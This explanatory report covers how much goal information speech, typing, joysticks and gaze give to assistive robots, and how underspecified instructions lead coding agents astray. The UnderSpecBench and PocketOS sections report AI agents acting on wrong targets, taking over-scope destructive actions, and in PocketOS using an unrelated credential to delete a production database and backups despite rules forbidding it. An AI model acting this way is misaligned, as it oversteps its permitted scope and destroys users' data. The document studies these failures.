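Speech is much faster, averaging about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, according to Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019) in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*. These bits measure how hard it is to guess the next syllable, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary from CNRS, the French national research organisation. In a language with 5 bits per syllable, guessing the next one is as hard as choosing among 32 equally likely syllables, and with 8 bits it is as hard as choosing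 among 256. Speakers of languages with fewer bits per syllable talk faster, so the rate per second is nearly the same across languages.

By a rough estimate, typing conveys about 4 to 9 bits per second, assuming five characters per word. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts skilled typing at 40 to 80 words per minute, with most office workers near the lower figure. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* cites an estimate by Cover that English text contains about 1.3 bits per letter.

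| Input | Bits per second | What the bits measure |
|---|---|---|
| Joystick or analogue stick | 1.5–1.8 | Speed and precision in hitting a marked target |
| Gaze with a key press | 3.8 | Speed and precision in hitting a marked target |
| Mouse | 3.8–4.9 | Speed and precision in hitting a marked target |
| Typing | about 4–9 (estimate) | How hard the next letter is to guess |
| Speech | about 39 | How hard the next syllable is to guess |

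The table doesn't show that an assistant learns twenty times as much from speech as from a joystick. Even its figures for speech and typing aren't directly comparable. People speak at 125 to 175 words per minute, which comes to only 14 to 19 bits per second if speech is counted by the letter, as typing is.

There may also be a limit on how fast people can decide what to communicate. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey in which Zheng and Meister found that typing, movement, perception and memory all run at around 10 bits per second, counting only information that changes the outcome of the task, such as which key a typist presses. They suggest, half in jest, that typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might be no faster than making a phone call. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski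 that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement.

### Why the rate is not information about the goal

In the pointing experiments, the computer marked the target before the person moved. MacKenzie and colleagues used a purple crosshair, and Zhang and MacKenzie highlighted the circle. Because the goal was already known, the movement revealed nothing about it. The 1.8 bits per second measure how well people can hit a known target with a joystick.

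A command also can't remove more uncertainty about the goal than the robot started with. At the table with eight objects, the limit is three bits. A polite three-second request for the blue mug next to the kettle carries over 100 bits by Coupé and colleagues' measure, but at most three of them help the robot choose an object, and the rest concern the wording.

A joystick is fast enough for choosing an object, since at 1.8 bits per second a user could pick one of eight items from an on-screen menu in about two seconds. Assistive robots that offer a fixed list of goals work much like this. When the user steers the arm directly, most of the joystick's capacity goes to controlling movement, and the robot learns about the goal only as a by-product.

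The same applies to gaze. Zhang and MacKenzie's participants deliberately looked at the target to select it, whereas Aronson and Admoni's looked around naturally, so their gaze often didn't show which cup they wanted.

A menu is impractical when there are too many goals to display. Language doesn't require a menu, because people can combine familiar words to describe a goal that the designers never listed. For typed instructions, this ability probably matters more than how many bits of information they convey per second.

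### How much people choose to specify

People may not use all of a rich communication channel. In *Balancing Shared Autonomy with Human-Robot Communication*, Scalise, Bisk and colleagues (2018) asked people to write instructions for HERB, a robot butler that had to clear a table by moving the cups onto a tray. HERB used one arm and moved one object at a time. The participants saw pictures of the table but didn't watch the robot carry out their instructions.

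HERB's planning software had to find an order in which the arm could reach all the cups. Three cups can be ordered in 6 ways and seven cups in 5,040. If every order is equally likely, the uncertainty about the order is 2.6 bits for three cups and 12.3 bits for seven.

In a pilot study, nine people wrote instructions for ten scenes with three to seven cups. Most wrote something like "Place all cups in the tray", which specifies the result but not the order. One person began by listing every cup, got bored and switched to vague wording. Afterwards, the researchers asked the participants to turn their instructions into explicit sequences. The software planned faster with these sequences than on its own, so the participants had left useful knowledge out of their instructions.

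The researchers then explained that planning is harder for HERB when there are few clear paths to a cup. Without being told how to write, the participants switched to long instructions that gave the complete order. Scalise and colleagues suggest that the earlier instructions were vaguer because participants had overestimated the robot's planner. People generally give as much detail as they think the listener needs.

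A larger online experiment with fifty people who knew nothing about robotics confirmed the shift. Participants used a mixture of styles at first, but nearly all specified complete orders once they had learned about HERB's limitations. After the researchers told them that HERB could also understand constraints and partial orders, some switched to instructions about groups of objects.

Participants rated how mentally demanding each instruction was to write. Vague instructions were as easy to write for complicated scenes as for simple ones, whereas specifying a complete order became tiring as scenes grew more complicated. Instructions about groups were less demanding than complete orders and still made planning much faster. Counting the possible orders helps explain why. Six objects can go in 720 different orders, which amounts to 9.5 bits of uncertainty. If three are red and three are blue,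 "red ones first" leaves only 36 orders. That instruction removes 4.3 bits, and removing the other 5.2 would mean going through the objects one by one.

Another fifty people wrote instructions for tables with 24 objects, where specifying a complete order would take 79 bits. They strongly preferred high-level instructions, and many described a general method. A rule such as "always take the closest cup" can determine the whole order in a few words, if the robot can apply it. In 2018, Scalise and colleagues knew of no system that could turn hints like these into plans.

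Even after learning about HERB's limitations, people in this experiment mostly gave partial orders or talked about groups. Complete orders became more common only when the researchers described the kinds of instruction they wanted, and were still half as common as in the simpler scenes. Mental demand rose after the training and stayed high, and people became less satisfied with their instructions.

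Since all participants went through the stages in the same order, boredom may explain some of the later ratings. It doesn't explain why mental demand fell again in the first online experiment when people learned they could use simpler instructions. Participants also never saw a vague instruction fail, and seeing that might have persuaded more of them to add detail.

For the cups, the vague instruction only added planning time, because the user presumably didn't care which cup went first. Scalise and colleagues also mention packing a suitcase, where someone might want their toiletries on top. The order then matters to the user, but "pack my suitcase" specifies it no more than "place all cups in the tray" does. If people treat language-model agents as they treated HERB, they may give short instructions for large jobs to an agent that seems very capable. $H(G)$ would then go up while people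 put less effort into $I(G;U)$, though this is a long extrapolation from cups on a table.

### Larger goal sets without language

Language-model agents receive instructions in words rather than through joystick movements, and they also face a larger set of possible goals than joystick-controlled robots do. Comparing the two kinds of system directly therefore can't show which difference matters. Some recent robots help separate these differences because they still infer the goal from movement but consider many more possible goals.

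*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* presents vision-only shared autonomy (VOSA), which replaces the designers' list of objects with a camera on the robot's wrist. The software locates each object in view and treats it as a possible goal. Its confidence in a goal depends on how close the robot's hand is to the object and how directly the user is steering towards it. Eighteen people compared VOSA with plain joystick control and with the same kind of assistance based on a list of known goals.

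When the list was complete, VOSA was significantly faster than the plain joystick, and its completion time was within 10.5% of the known-goal assistance's. In another task, the list contained only two objects, and the user had to grasp a third that stood behind and between them. The known-goal robot kept pulling towards the wrong objects. Participants did significantly better with the plain joystick, and one thought the robot was "stuck in an infinite loop". On a 1-to-7 scale, they rated their frustration at 5.3 with the known-goal robot, 2.1 with VOSA and 1.6 with the plain joystick. Nobody preferred the known-goal robot for this task.

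The researchers deliberately made the task easy with a joystick and hard for the known-goal robot, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice. It does show that measuring uncertainty over a list of goals can understate it, because a robot with two listed goals can never have more than one bit of uncertainty, even if the user wants something else. Using the camera added a third object, which raised the measured uncertainty, and the robot became more useful. VOSA still relied on the researchers to list the places where objects could go, and finding an object doesn't reveal what the user wants to do with it.

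*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Casper, that partly solves that problem for a wheeled robot with two arms. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, lists plausible combinations of a skill and an object in the scene, such as pouring into the pot or pressing the door button. As the user steers the robot, the model chooses the combination that best fits the movement so far. Casper runs this step several times in parallel and offers to take over only if enough of the answers agree. The user then accepts or rejects the offer with a key press.

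Thirteen able-bodied people attempted multi-step tasks, succeeding in 88.9% of cases with Casper and 76.4% with no assistance. With two older kinds of assistance, which inferred the object from the hand's distance to it, they succeeded in only 45.0% and 40.3%. As with VOSA, poor guesses about the goal were worse than no help. The older methods had some advantage in this comparison, since Casper supplied the skill the user wanted and they only had to identify the object.

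One of the older methods, for example, predicted that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the robot's hand had moved near it. Casper correctly predicted the pan. In a separate test on recorded movements, adding a noisily optimal model of the user's joystick input to the distance-based method made little difference on average. Casper's advantage came mostly from information about what people normally do with pasta, which reduces $H(G)$ before the user moves.

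Common sense isn't always enough to identify the user's goal. When a user was holding a toy between a basket and a bag, either was a reasonable place to put it, so Casper had to wait for more movement. Its accuracy improved with longer recordings up to about 100 time steps, then levelled off. Its goal set covers only skills and objects, so it can't represent a particular path or style of movement.

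Jia, Qu and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) removed the fixed list of skills as well. In *I See What You Want*, they asked models to watch a robot controlled by a person and describe its ongoing action and its mission in their own words. The ongoing action is the current step, such as picking up an apple, and the mission is the immediate goal that step serves. Seeing the robot grasp the apple doesn't show whether the apple should go on a plate, into a basket or to another person.

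The researchers scored each description by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, with a maximum score of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.581 for the action and 0.554 for the mission. An open model that the team fine-tuned on thousands of labelled robot recordings scored 0.825 and 0.821. In test cases where neither label had appeared in the training data, its scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717, still well above any other model's.

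These scores don't measure how often a model got the goal right. Some of the gain may come from learning how the dataset words its labels, which raises the score even if the model understands the scene no better. The labels also leave out some of the hardest cases, because the team grouped actions into a longer mission only if the next step was unambiguous. For an apple with no obvious destination, the whole mission could be "pick up the apple".

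The trained model scored 0.776 for the mission at the start of an action, when it had only the opening image and a list of the steps completed so far. The score rose to only 0.849 by the time the action was nearly finished. The movement itself therefore added relatively little to what the model could predict from the scene, the earlier steps and its training.

Jia and colleagues also used the predictions to let a real robot take over partway through five tasks, once the person had approved the predicted mission. People spent 39.8% less time steering with the trained model than with GPT-5.6 Luna, but there were only five trials per task. The robot also moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so people who steered less didn't always finish sooner. The model still made mistakes, and it had no reliable measure of confidence to show when to trust it. When the plate and the basket are equally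 plausible, the model has to wait until the arm moves towards one of them, whereas a person who can speak could have said "on the plate" before the robot touched the apple.

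## What happens when users can both speak and steer

Saying "on the plate" tells the robot where the apple should go, but the arm still has to get it there. Several research groups have had people operate the same robot by language alone, by joystick alone and by both together. These studies come closest to a direct test of how much language helps, but their success rates don't distinguish between two kinds of failure. The robot may fail to identify the goal and reach for the wrong cup, or it may reach for the right cup and knock it over. A clearer instruction would not prevent the second kind.

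### Instructions that change what the joystick does

In modal control, each joystick axis has a fixed meaning in each mode. In *LILA* (Karamcheti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2021), the meaning depends on the user's instruction. After "grab the cereal bowl", for example, one axis might control the distance between the robot's hand and the bowl, and the other the hand's angle. After "pour the milk into the cup", one might tilt the jug and the other raise or lower it.

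The robot learns these meanings from demonstrations, in which researchers move the arm through each task by hand. One neural network compresses every recorded movement into two numbers, because the joystick has two axes. A second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the original movement from them:

$$a = \mathrm{Dec}(s,\ell,z)$$

Here $s$ is the arm's current position, $\ell$ is the instruction, $z$ is the pair of numbers and $a$ is the movement of the arm's seven joints. After training, the user supplies $z$ with the joystick. The instruction selects the task, but the user steers throughout and can stop at any time.

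Earlier versions of this method took no language input $\ell$, so they couldn't distinguish tasks that pass through the same positions. A hand next to a milk jug might be about to lift the jug, pour from it or push it aside. When Karamcheti and colleagues removed this input from their system, even an expert user couldn't get the hand all the way to the object, because the axes no longer produced meaningful motions near it.

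In a simpler problem, a point had to move from the centre of a cross to one of its four tips. Without language, a control with one axis never succeeded. Adding either an instruction or a second axis solved the problem, because either one supplied the missing information about the goal.

LILA replaces each new instruction with the stored one closest in meaning. For example, one participant's "yellow in purple" became "pick up the yellow banana and place it into the purple basket". To collect the stored instructions, the researchers showed videos of the tasks to online workers, asked for a short instruction for each, and kept the answers of 15 workers. Since there were only five tasks, an instruction had to supply at most 2.3 bits of information. A request for anything else would also be matched to one of the five, so LILA has the same weakness as a robot with a fixed list of goals.

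Ten university students tested LILA, four of whom had steered a robot arm before. The tasks were to put a banana in a basket, move the basket to a tray, move a cereal bowl to the tray, and pour marbles, which stood in for milk, into the bowl or a coffee cup. Each student did two randomly chosen tasks with LILA, with ordinary modal control, and with a robot that received only the instruction and acted alone. The language-only robot was trained to imitate 30 demonstrations of each task, twice as many as LILA.

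Karamcheti and colleagues scored four stages: touching the object, grasping it, bringing it to the target and completing the task. LILA did significantly better than both alternatives across these stages, but its success rate fell steeply at the last one, where the students had to control fine movements such as pouring. The language-only robot moved smoothly towards the right object but often failed soon after reaching it.

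The matching results suggest that this robot usually received the right goal. The system matched every instruction to the correct task in four of the five tasks, and 67% of instructions in the fifth, pouring into the bowl. These percentages are based on few instructions, since an average of only four students attempted each task. But LILA and the language-only robot used the same matching method, so a difference in how well they identified the task is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

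On a project page called *il ablation*, the LILA team writes that the language-only robot "knows where everything is, and what the user's objective is". The team compared LILA with this robot on three tasks, using ten demonstrations of each. LILA completed all three tasks and the language-only robot completed none. The same instructions could have worked with more training. With 20 demonstrations, the language-only robot grasped the cup, and the researchers estimated that it would need 50 to 100 per task to succeed.

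After the robot started to move, many of the students called out corrections such as "a little to the right" and "no, grasp it by the handle!", which LILA couldn't use. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2023) later extended LILA to accept spoken corrections.

"A little to the right" corrects a movement that has gone off course, while "Grasp it by the handle" may add something the user wanted all along but hadn't mentioned. In that case, the robot had identified the task but not the whole goal, and a score for grasping would record the error as poor execution.

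### A model that proposes movements

LILA moves only with the user's help. In the newer Assistron, the robot can act on a spoken command without joystick input. Assistron uses an existing vision-language-action model, π0.5, which turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Song and colleagues added joystick control without training the model further.

For a given instruction and scene, the model defines a probability distribution over the next short sequence of movements. This is the prior, the system's expectation before the user touches the joystick. When the user does push the stick, Assistron treats the push as an imprecise measurement of the movement the user intends and applies Bayes' rule:

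$$p(a \mid u) \propto p(u \mid a)\,p(a)$$

where $a$ is the sequence of movements and $u$ is the joystick command. The shared-autonomy systems described earlier use the same rule to update the probabilities of goals. Assistron applies it to movements and keeps no list of goals. It assumes that pushes scatter around the intended movement in a bell curve. The narrower this curve, the more closely the robot follows the joystick.

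Suppose a box stands in the way and the model assigns equal probability to the hand needing to pass 20 cm to the left or right of the box's centre, with a standard deviation of 10 cm around each path. The user's push indicates 10 cm to the right, also with a standard deviation of 10 cm. By Bayes' rule, the probability of passing on the right rises from 0.5 to 0.88, and the most likely path on that side is now 15 cm from the centre. Averaging the push equally with a plan to pass on the left would send the hand 5 cm left of the centre, probably into the box.

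Assistron approximates this calculation by adjusting the movement step by step while the model generates it. When people used the system to put a grape in a drawer, the hand took a significantly shorter path than with simple blending or with the joystick alone.

The model normally moves the arm by itself until the hand is about to touch something. A camera on the robot's wrist helps detect this moment. If the model is also about to open or close the gripper, Assistron prompts the user to take over. The user can also step in at any other time.

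### Success with words, with a joystick and with both

Song and colleagues tested Assistron with 17 novices, none of whom had a disability. They saw a picture of a tidied table and had seven minutes to make the real table match it. They had to open a drawer, put a grape in it, put an avocado in a box, and place a pen in a red cup and toothpaste in a blue one. The robot didn't have the picture, so the participants had to make up their own instructions. They attempted the task with Assistron, with the joystick alone, and with the voice-directed vision-language-action model alone.

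*SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison with 14 able-bodied people and the same base model. In this system, the model acts until the user moves a gamepad's controls. One version then gives the user full control, another mixes the two movements equally, and a third sets the model's share by how closely its direction agrees with the user's. The paper doesn't describe participants writing the instructions, so its results concern steering rather than wording. The table gives success rates for both studies, with a range where Zhou and colleagues tested several versions.

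| Study | Model alone | Manual control alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, real robot | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0–75.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, real robot | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3–77.4% |

The model did badly on its own in both studies, but people steering by hand did far better in Song and colleagues' study than in Zhou and colleagues'. Zhou's participants watched the real robot through a webcam, had 50 seconds per attempt and failed at once if they knocked something over. Song's participants had seven minutes for five subtasks, which was enough for most of them to finish by hand. That left little room for a model that does part of the steering to raise the success rate.

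Assistron did reduce effort. Participants took slightly longer with it than with the joystick alone (324.5 seconds against 305.9), but they used the joystick for only 41.7% of that time and their voice for another 14.8%. Song and colleagues describe this as halving the time spent in active control. Based on the averages, joystick use fell by more than half, from about 306 seconds to 135, but joystick use and speech together took 183 seconds, a reduction of about 40%.

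On a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, participants reported significantly less mental and physical effort with Assistron than with the joystick alone. Directing the model by voice took the least physical effort but was the most frustrating, and every attempt ran out of time. Participants found Assistron quicker and easier to use than the joystick, though they trusted it less. People who were slow with the joystick benefited most from Assistron.

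Song and colleagues blame the model's low success rate mainly on spatial imprecision, but they don't report how many failures had which cause. In another kind of error, one user had opened the drawer and said "put the grape in the drawer", but the robot stayed at the drawer and didn't go to fetch the grape until the user steered it away. They say confusions like this also explain why Assistron's success rate was slightly lower than the joystick's.

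Assistron's 91.3% success rate doesn't show that the model usually understood the goal. A user with a joystick can correct a misjudged grasp, but can also steer the robot away from the wrong object. People completed 96.3% of the subtasks without the model, so they could have succeeded with it even if it often misunderstood the goal.

Zhou and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from a simulation. They told the model to put a packet of cream cheese in a basket and moved the packet further and further from its position in training. When the packet was at least 15 cm from that position, the model succeeded in 22.9% of attempts, while an expert who could step in succeeded in over 93%. The instruction and the goal were the same at every distance, so ambiguity can't explain the decline.

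They also ran ten simulated tasks in which either the instruction changed or objects swapped places. The model alone succeeded in 15.0% of attempts. It may well have misidentified the goal in some of the failures, since the robot sometimes carried out the wrong task. But that doesn't make the instruction ambiguous, because a person could read "put the cream cheese in the basket" correctly while a model that had learned to reach for the usual spot kept doing so.

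### Users with paralysis

Zhou and colleagues also tested their system with a 40-year-old man who has quadriplegia, in his own home, because able-bodied students and novices can't show how well these systems suit the people who need them most. He steered with large joysticks and buttons, using the remaining movement in his shoulders. With the model's help, he completed the real tasks 15.5% faster than without it, and just as successfully. In simulation, he was faster and more successful.

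Even so, he ranked manual control first in both settings. On the real robot, he rated its workload at 27.5 out of 100, compared with 36.7 to 44.2 for the three shared versions. The able-bodied participants had rated manual control at 53.8 on average, and none of them ranked it first on the real robot. The man was very experienced with robot arms but had no training with the shared system, so his preference might have changed with practice. His preference also fits the earlier observation that users with motor impairments may value control for its own sake. A robot that understands an instruction perfectly could still leave such a user dissatisfied if it does too much of the work.

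*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) describes another home study, in which a user controlled a mobile robot with electrical signals from their muscles. Shared autonomy saved the most time when the robot had to cross several rooms and line up with distant objects. Manual control was sometimes just as fast when the user had a close view.

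The wording of requests did matter here. Over several sessions, the user adapted by saying "cup with lid" instead of "cup" and "energy drink" instead of "can", and by putting objects where the robot's camera could see them. Performance with shared autonomy improved, but it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the wording. The longer phrases also don't prove that the short ones were ambiguous, because the software may have been better at recognising an energy drink than a can.

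### When speech is the worse channel

Speech can also be a poor way to operate a robot. For *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation*, Peng, Crowder and colleagues (2025) asked five people to imagine that they had limited mobility and needed a robot to lean on. They walked with the robot through a narrow passage, fetched a bottle of water and came back. They controlled it by voice, by joystick, or by gripping a touch-sensitive sleeve on its arm. Software translated the grips into commands such as "turn left" or "stop".

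Participants rated the sleeve better than both alternatives on five of six measures, including frustration and physical demand. The joystick scored slightly better on the sixth, feeling rushed. Four of the five participants found the speech recognition imperfect and complained that repeating commands was tedious, especially for large turns. Each "turn left" command turned the robot 15 degrees, so a right-angled turn took six commands. Three participants found the joystick frustrating to use while carrying water.

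Results from five people pretending to have an impairment are weak evidence about people who have one. Such small groups aren't unusual in this field. *Efficient Self-Attention Model for Speech Recognition-Based Assistive Robots Control* compared spoken commands with a joystick in four participants, all able-bodied.

Speech loses its advantage when every word specifies only the next small movement. Peng and colleagues' users chose among a few spoken directions and waited for the robot to respond to each, rather than saying "take me to the table". A system that accepted destinations would need far fewer commands, but it would also have to find its own way through the passage.

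### How much ambiguity there was to begin with

In LILA and Assistron, participants had a definite goal that was easy to describe. LILA had to distinguish only five tasks. Song and colleagues used a picture that showed exactly how the table should look at the end, and the two cups had different colours. Participants did not have to decide what counted as a tidy table or tell the robot not to touch a fragile glass.

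The participants also broke the task into smaller parts for the robot. In the run that Song and colleagues show in detail, the user gave six instructions for five subtasks and could see how the robot responded to each instruction before giving the next.

These studies support the claim that a short sentence can usually identify the user's goal when there are only a few distinct goals and the user knows which one they want. LILA's controller without language failed, which shows how useful that sentence is. The user can then use the joystick to supply details that are hard to put into words, such as exactly where to grasp a bowl or how far to tilt a cup. The studies did not test how well the same sentence would work with a hundred possible tasks, or with a user who hadn't seen the final picture.

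A better test of ambiguity would include instructions that fit more than one object, and would score which object the robot reached for separately from whether it picked the object up. LILA comes close to this separate scoring by measuring whether the robot touched the right object, but its instructions were meant to be clear.

Poor execution can also hide misunderstandings. If a robot drops the pen before it reaches the cups, no one learns which cup it would have chosen. Software agents usually have less trouble carrying out an action, so an agent that misidentifies "the old one" can delete the wrong item on the first attempt, before the user sees any sign of trouble.

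## What instructions leave out

A developer who types "Get rid of the old branch" may leave the same kind of gap as the one who told an agent to delete "the old one". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and the command to delete it needs its exact name and has to run in a particular copy of the project. If the instruction doesn't supply these details, the agent can ask for them, look for them or pick something plausible. It often has clues, such as a file name, an earlier message or what people usually mean by similar requests. But if there were three old branches and the agent reports only "I've deleted the old branch", the user has no reason to suspect that there were others.

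An instruction can leave open at least five things:

- the operation, such as whether to delete something or archive it
- the object, such as which branch to delete
- the scope, such as whether the change may affect the live system as well as the test copy
- the manner, such as whether to rank the "top customers" by revenue or by number of orders
- the stopping point, since "improve the tests" could take ten minutes or a week

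The gaps in instructions multiply. Suppose a company has two copies of a project, each with the same three old login branches. The wordings in this table are invented.

| Instruction | What the agent still has to choose | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the branch temp/login-test from the test copy" | Nothing | 1 |
| "Delete temp/login-test" | Which copy | 2 |
| "Delete the old login branch" | Which copy and which branch | 6 |
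| "Get rid of the old login branch" | Which copy, which branch, and whether to delete or archive it | 12 |
| "Tidy up before the release" | All of these, what else to tidy and when to stop | Too many to count |

All five sound like things a developer might type, and the agent can act on any of them.

### Spoken requests to a wheelchair robot

People leave similar gaps when they talk to a robot. In *A Multimodal Data Collection Framework for Dialogue-Driven Assistive Robotics to Clarify Ambiguities* (Liu, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026), five people gave spoken requests to a wheelchair with a robot arm. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, the researchers told participants that the robot was intelligent and could hold a conversation, but an operator in another room controlled it and answered through software that disguised the operator's voice. The operator saw the scene only through the robot's cameras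 and so had to ask roughly what a robot would need to ask.

Participants had the robot open a door, open a drawer, bring them a drink, fetch fruit and throw away rubbish. The team recorded 66 trials and kept the 53 in which the operator finished the task without dropping or hitting anything. They counted a command as specific if it gave an action and an identifiable target, even if it left details such as the grip to the robot. They sorted the ambiguous commands into five types:

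- Spatial: the place or direction is unclear, as in "Place it far away from me".
- Referential: several objects fit the description.
- Intent and pragmatic: the user gives only a vague goal or a hint, such as "I'm hungry".
- Temporal and incremental: words such as "again" or "more" leave the timing or amount open.
- Out of scope: the robot's cameras can't see the target.

Fetching fruit took the most conversation and produced the most referential ambiguity. One participant asked for the apple in front of them, and the robot had to ask whether they meant the one on the left or in the centre. Opening a drawer took the least conversation, because "Open the top drawer" identified the target. In the cleaning task, the robot often had to ask where things were.

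These differences between tasks largely reflect how the researchers arranged the room, with several apples on the table and the bin out of the robot's view. The cleaning results rest on only four trials, and none of the participants had used assistive technology before. A person interpreted every request, so the study can't show whether software would have noticed the same gaps. It does show that a request can be ambiguous in one room and clear in another. "The apple" or "the old branch" is a full specification if there is only one.

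### Guessing on a company's systems

Ji and colleagues built a benchmark called UnderSpecBench to test how coding agents respond to well-meant but incomplete instructions. It has 69 families of tasks from DevOps, the work of releasing software and keeping it running. Typical tasks are deleting a temporary branch, undoing a release and silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For instance, the tasks that involve destroying data are based on GitLab's accidental deletion of its production database in 2017.

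For each family, the researchers wrote one fully explicit instruction by hand and produced 31 others by swapping in different phrases. The instructions vary along three axes:

- Clarity of intent has four levels, from a fully stated action to one with little context.
- Certainty of target also has four levels, from an object's full name to phrases such as "the old one" that fit several objects.
- Reach of consequences has two levels, a contained development system and a shared or live one where a mistake would spread.

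That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 instructions per family and 2,208 in total. The files, the tools and the correct action stay the same within a family, so any systematic change in behaviour should come from the wording.

Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness. Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 each ran in OpenCode, Haiku also ran in Claude Code, and Codex-5.1-mini also ran in Codex. The agents worked in isolated containers, and nobody had to approve their commands. This is fairly close to normal use, since Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, according to an Anthropic figure the paper cites.

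After each run, a program compared the system's state with its starting state and checked the changes against a list of things the agent should change and a list of things it must leave alone. A run was a safe success if the agent did what the user intended and nothing more. It was wrong-target if the agent acted on an unintended object, and over-scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary. An agent could pick the right branch and still be over-scope by using a command that also affected other branches. The published rates imply that 84–95% of wrong-target runs, depending on the configuration, were also over-scope.

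The main result is that 55.8–67.8% of runs broke at least one of these boundaries. The abstract gives this as a percentage of all runs, but the introduction gives it as a percentage of runs in which the agent acted. The results table supports the introduction. Haiku in Claude Code, for example, had a safe success in 21.4% of runs and broke a boundary in 27.0%, so it acted in 48.4%, and 27.0 is 55.8% of 48.4. As a share of all scored runs, violations ranged from 27.0% to 46.3%.

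The lower range shows how often giving the agent one of these instructions ended in a violation. The higher range shows how unreliable the agent's actions were once it had decided to act. The same table's figures for runs in which the agent did nothing that counted are too high to fit with the rest. Adding them to the safe successes and violations gives totals of 115–121%, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

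The overall rates also depend on how many vague instructions the researchers included. Three quarters of the 2,208 don't fully specify the target, and nobody knows how that compares with what developers type at work. The differences between levels are more informative. The next table gives them for all configurations together, ordered from the clearest wording to the vaguest or, in the last row, from contained to far-reaching consequences.

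| What changed | Agent acted | Safe success, when it acted | Wrong target, when it acted | Over-scope, when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of target | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Clarity of intent | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Reach of consequences | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

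A vague target did by far the most damage. Agents became slightly less willing to act, but their actions became much worse, so the share of all runs with a violation rose from about 23% to 54%. The safe success rate was 8.6%, lower than expected from an agent that picked one of three candidates at random and did nothing else wrong. Many agents evidently did more than choose the wrong item, since 87% of these actions were over-scope.

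Agents coped better when an instruction was vague about what to do than when it was vague about which object to act on. If only one object fits the description, an agent can often infer what to do with it from its current state and the available tools. Ji and colleagues conclude that users should above all name the exact target, which is also one of the easiest precautions to take.

Omissions don't explain every violation. About a third of the actions broke a boundary even when the instruction named the target exactly. Some of those instructions were vague about intent, but some agents may have used careless commands.

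### Higher stakes, same behaviour

The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the task on a contained system, and in 64.0% when it placed the task on a shared or live one. Outright refusals rose from 0.5% to 1.0%. When the agents acted, their error rates were nearly the same on both kinds of system.

A sensible assistant would be more careful where a mistake would do more harm, as in the earlier example of the test and live databases. It may well make sense to guess in the test database and ask in the live one, even if the instruction is equally vague in both. The agents in the benchmark barely made this distinction.

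The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence about targets. Consequences have only two levels, which differ only in wording. An agent that looked around the container would find the same files and tools either way, and might reasonably give those more weight than a phrase in the instruction. The vaguer levels of the intent axis also add hints that the system is live, so some of the drop in action along that axis might be caution about consequences.

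Another limitation is that Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and a stronger one might check more carefully before acting. DeepSeek-v4, which acted in 83.0% of runs, had both the most safe successes and the most violations. An agent that is willing to act therefore looks good on a test that counts only completed tasks.

### The PocketOS deletion

Ji and colleagues cite the PocketOS incident of April 2026 as an example of an instruction that did not specify its scope. Other accounts only partly support this interpretation.

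PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, said that the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's database and backups during a routine task without asking for confirmation (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). According to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, the agent had run into mismatched login credentials, looked for another access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could also delete data.

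Railway, which hosted the database, confirms much of this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the token gave access to the whole account and that Railway's system carried out the deletion immediately. The backups had looked unavailable to the customer, but Railway keeps separate copies for disasters and recovered the data, as Crane confirmed two days after the incident. Crane blamed the companies' systems and Railway was promoting its safety features, so both had an interest in how people saw the incident, but they agree that nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

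The instruction apparently didn't cover what to do about a login problem, so in that sense it did leave a gap. But the agent also had other instructions. In the explanation that Crane published, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested and another against guessing. Gizmodo notes that the agent had apparently received these rules as instructions. The rule about destructive commands referred to git, a tool for managing versions of code, and the agent had deleted the data in another way, but a human engineer would hardly have read the rule as permission to delete a database.

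The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, the copy for testing. This is weak evidence, since a model's later explanation of an action may not match what led to it. But if it is true, telling the agent to stay within staging might not have helped, because it thought it was doing so. A clearer statement of Crane's goal would not have corrected its mistake about how Railway's system worked. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion however Crane had phrased the task. Railway has since changed its system so that deletions requested by software can be undone for 48 hours, as deletions made on its website already could.

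### Removing details from longer jobs

UnderSpecBench's tasks are easy to complete, but it is hard to do no more than the user wanted. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies jobs with dozens or hundreds of steps, where a missing detail may also make success impossible. Its tasks come from three existing benchmarks: TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company; SWE-Bench Pro, which contains code repairs; and MCP-Atlas, whose tasks require various external tools. The researchers chose tasks on which models did reasonably well when given the full instruction.

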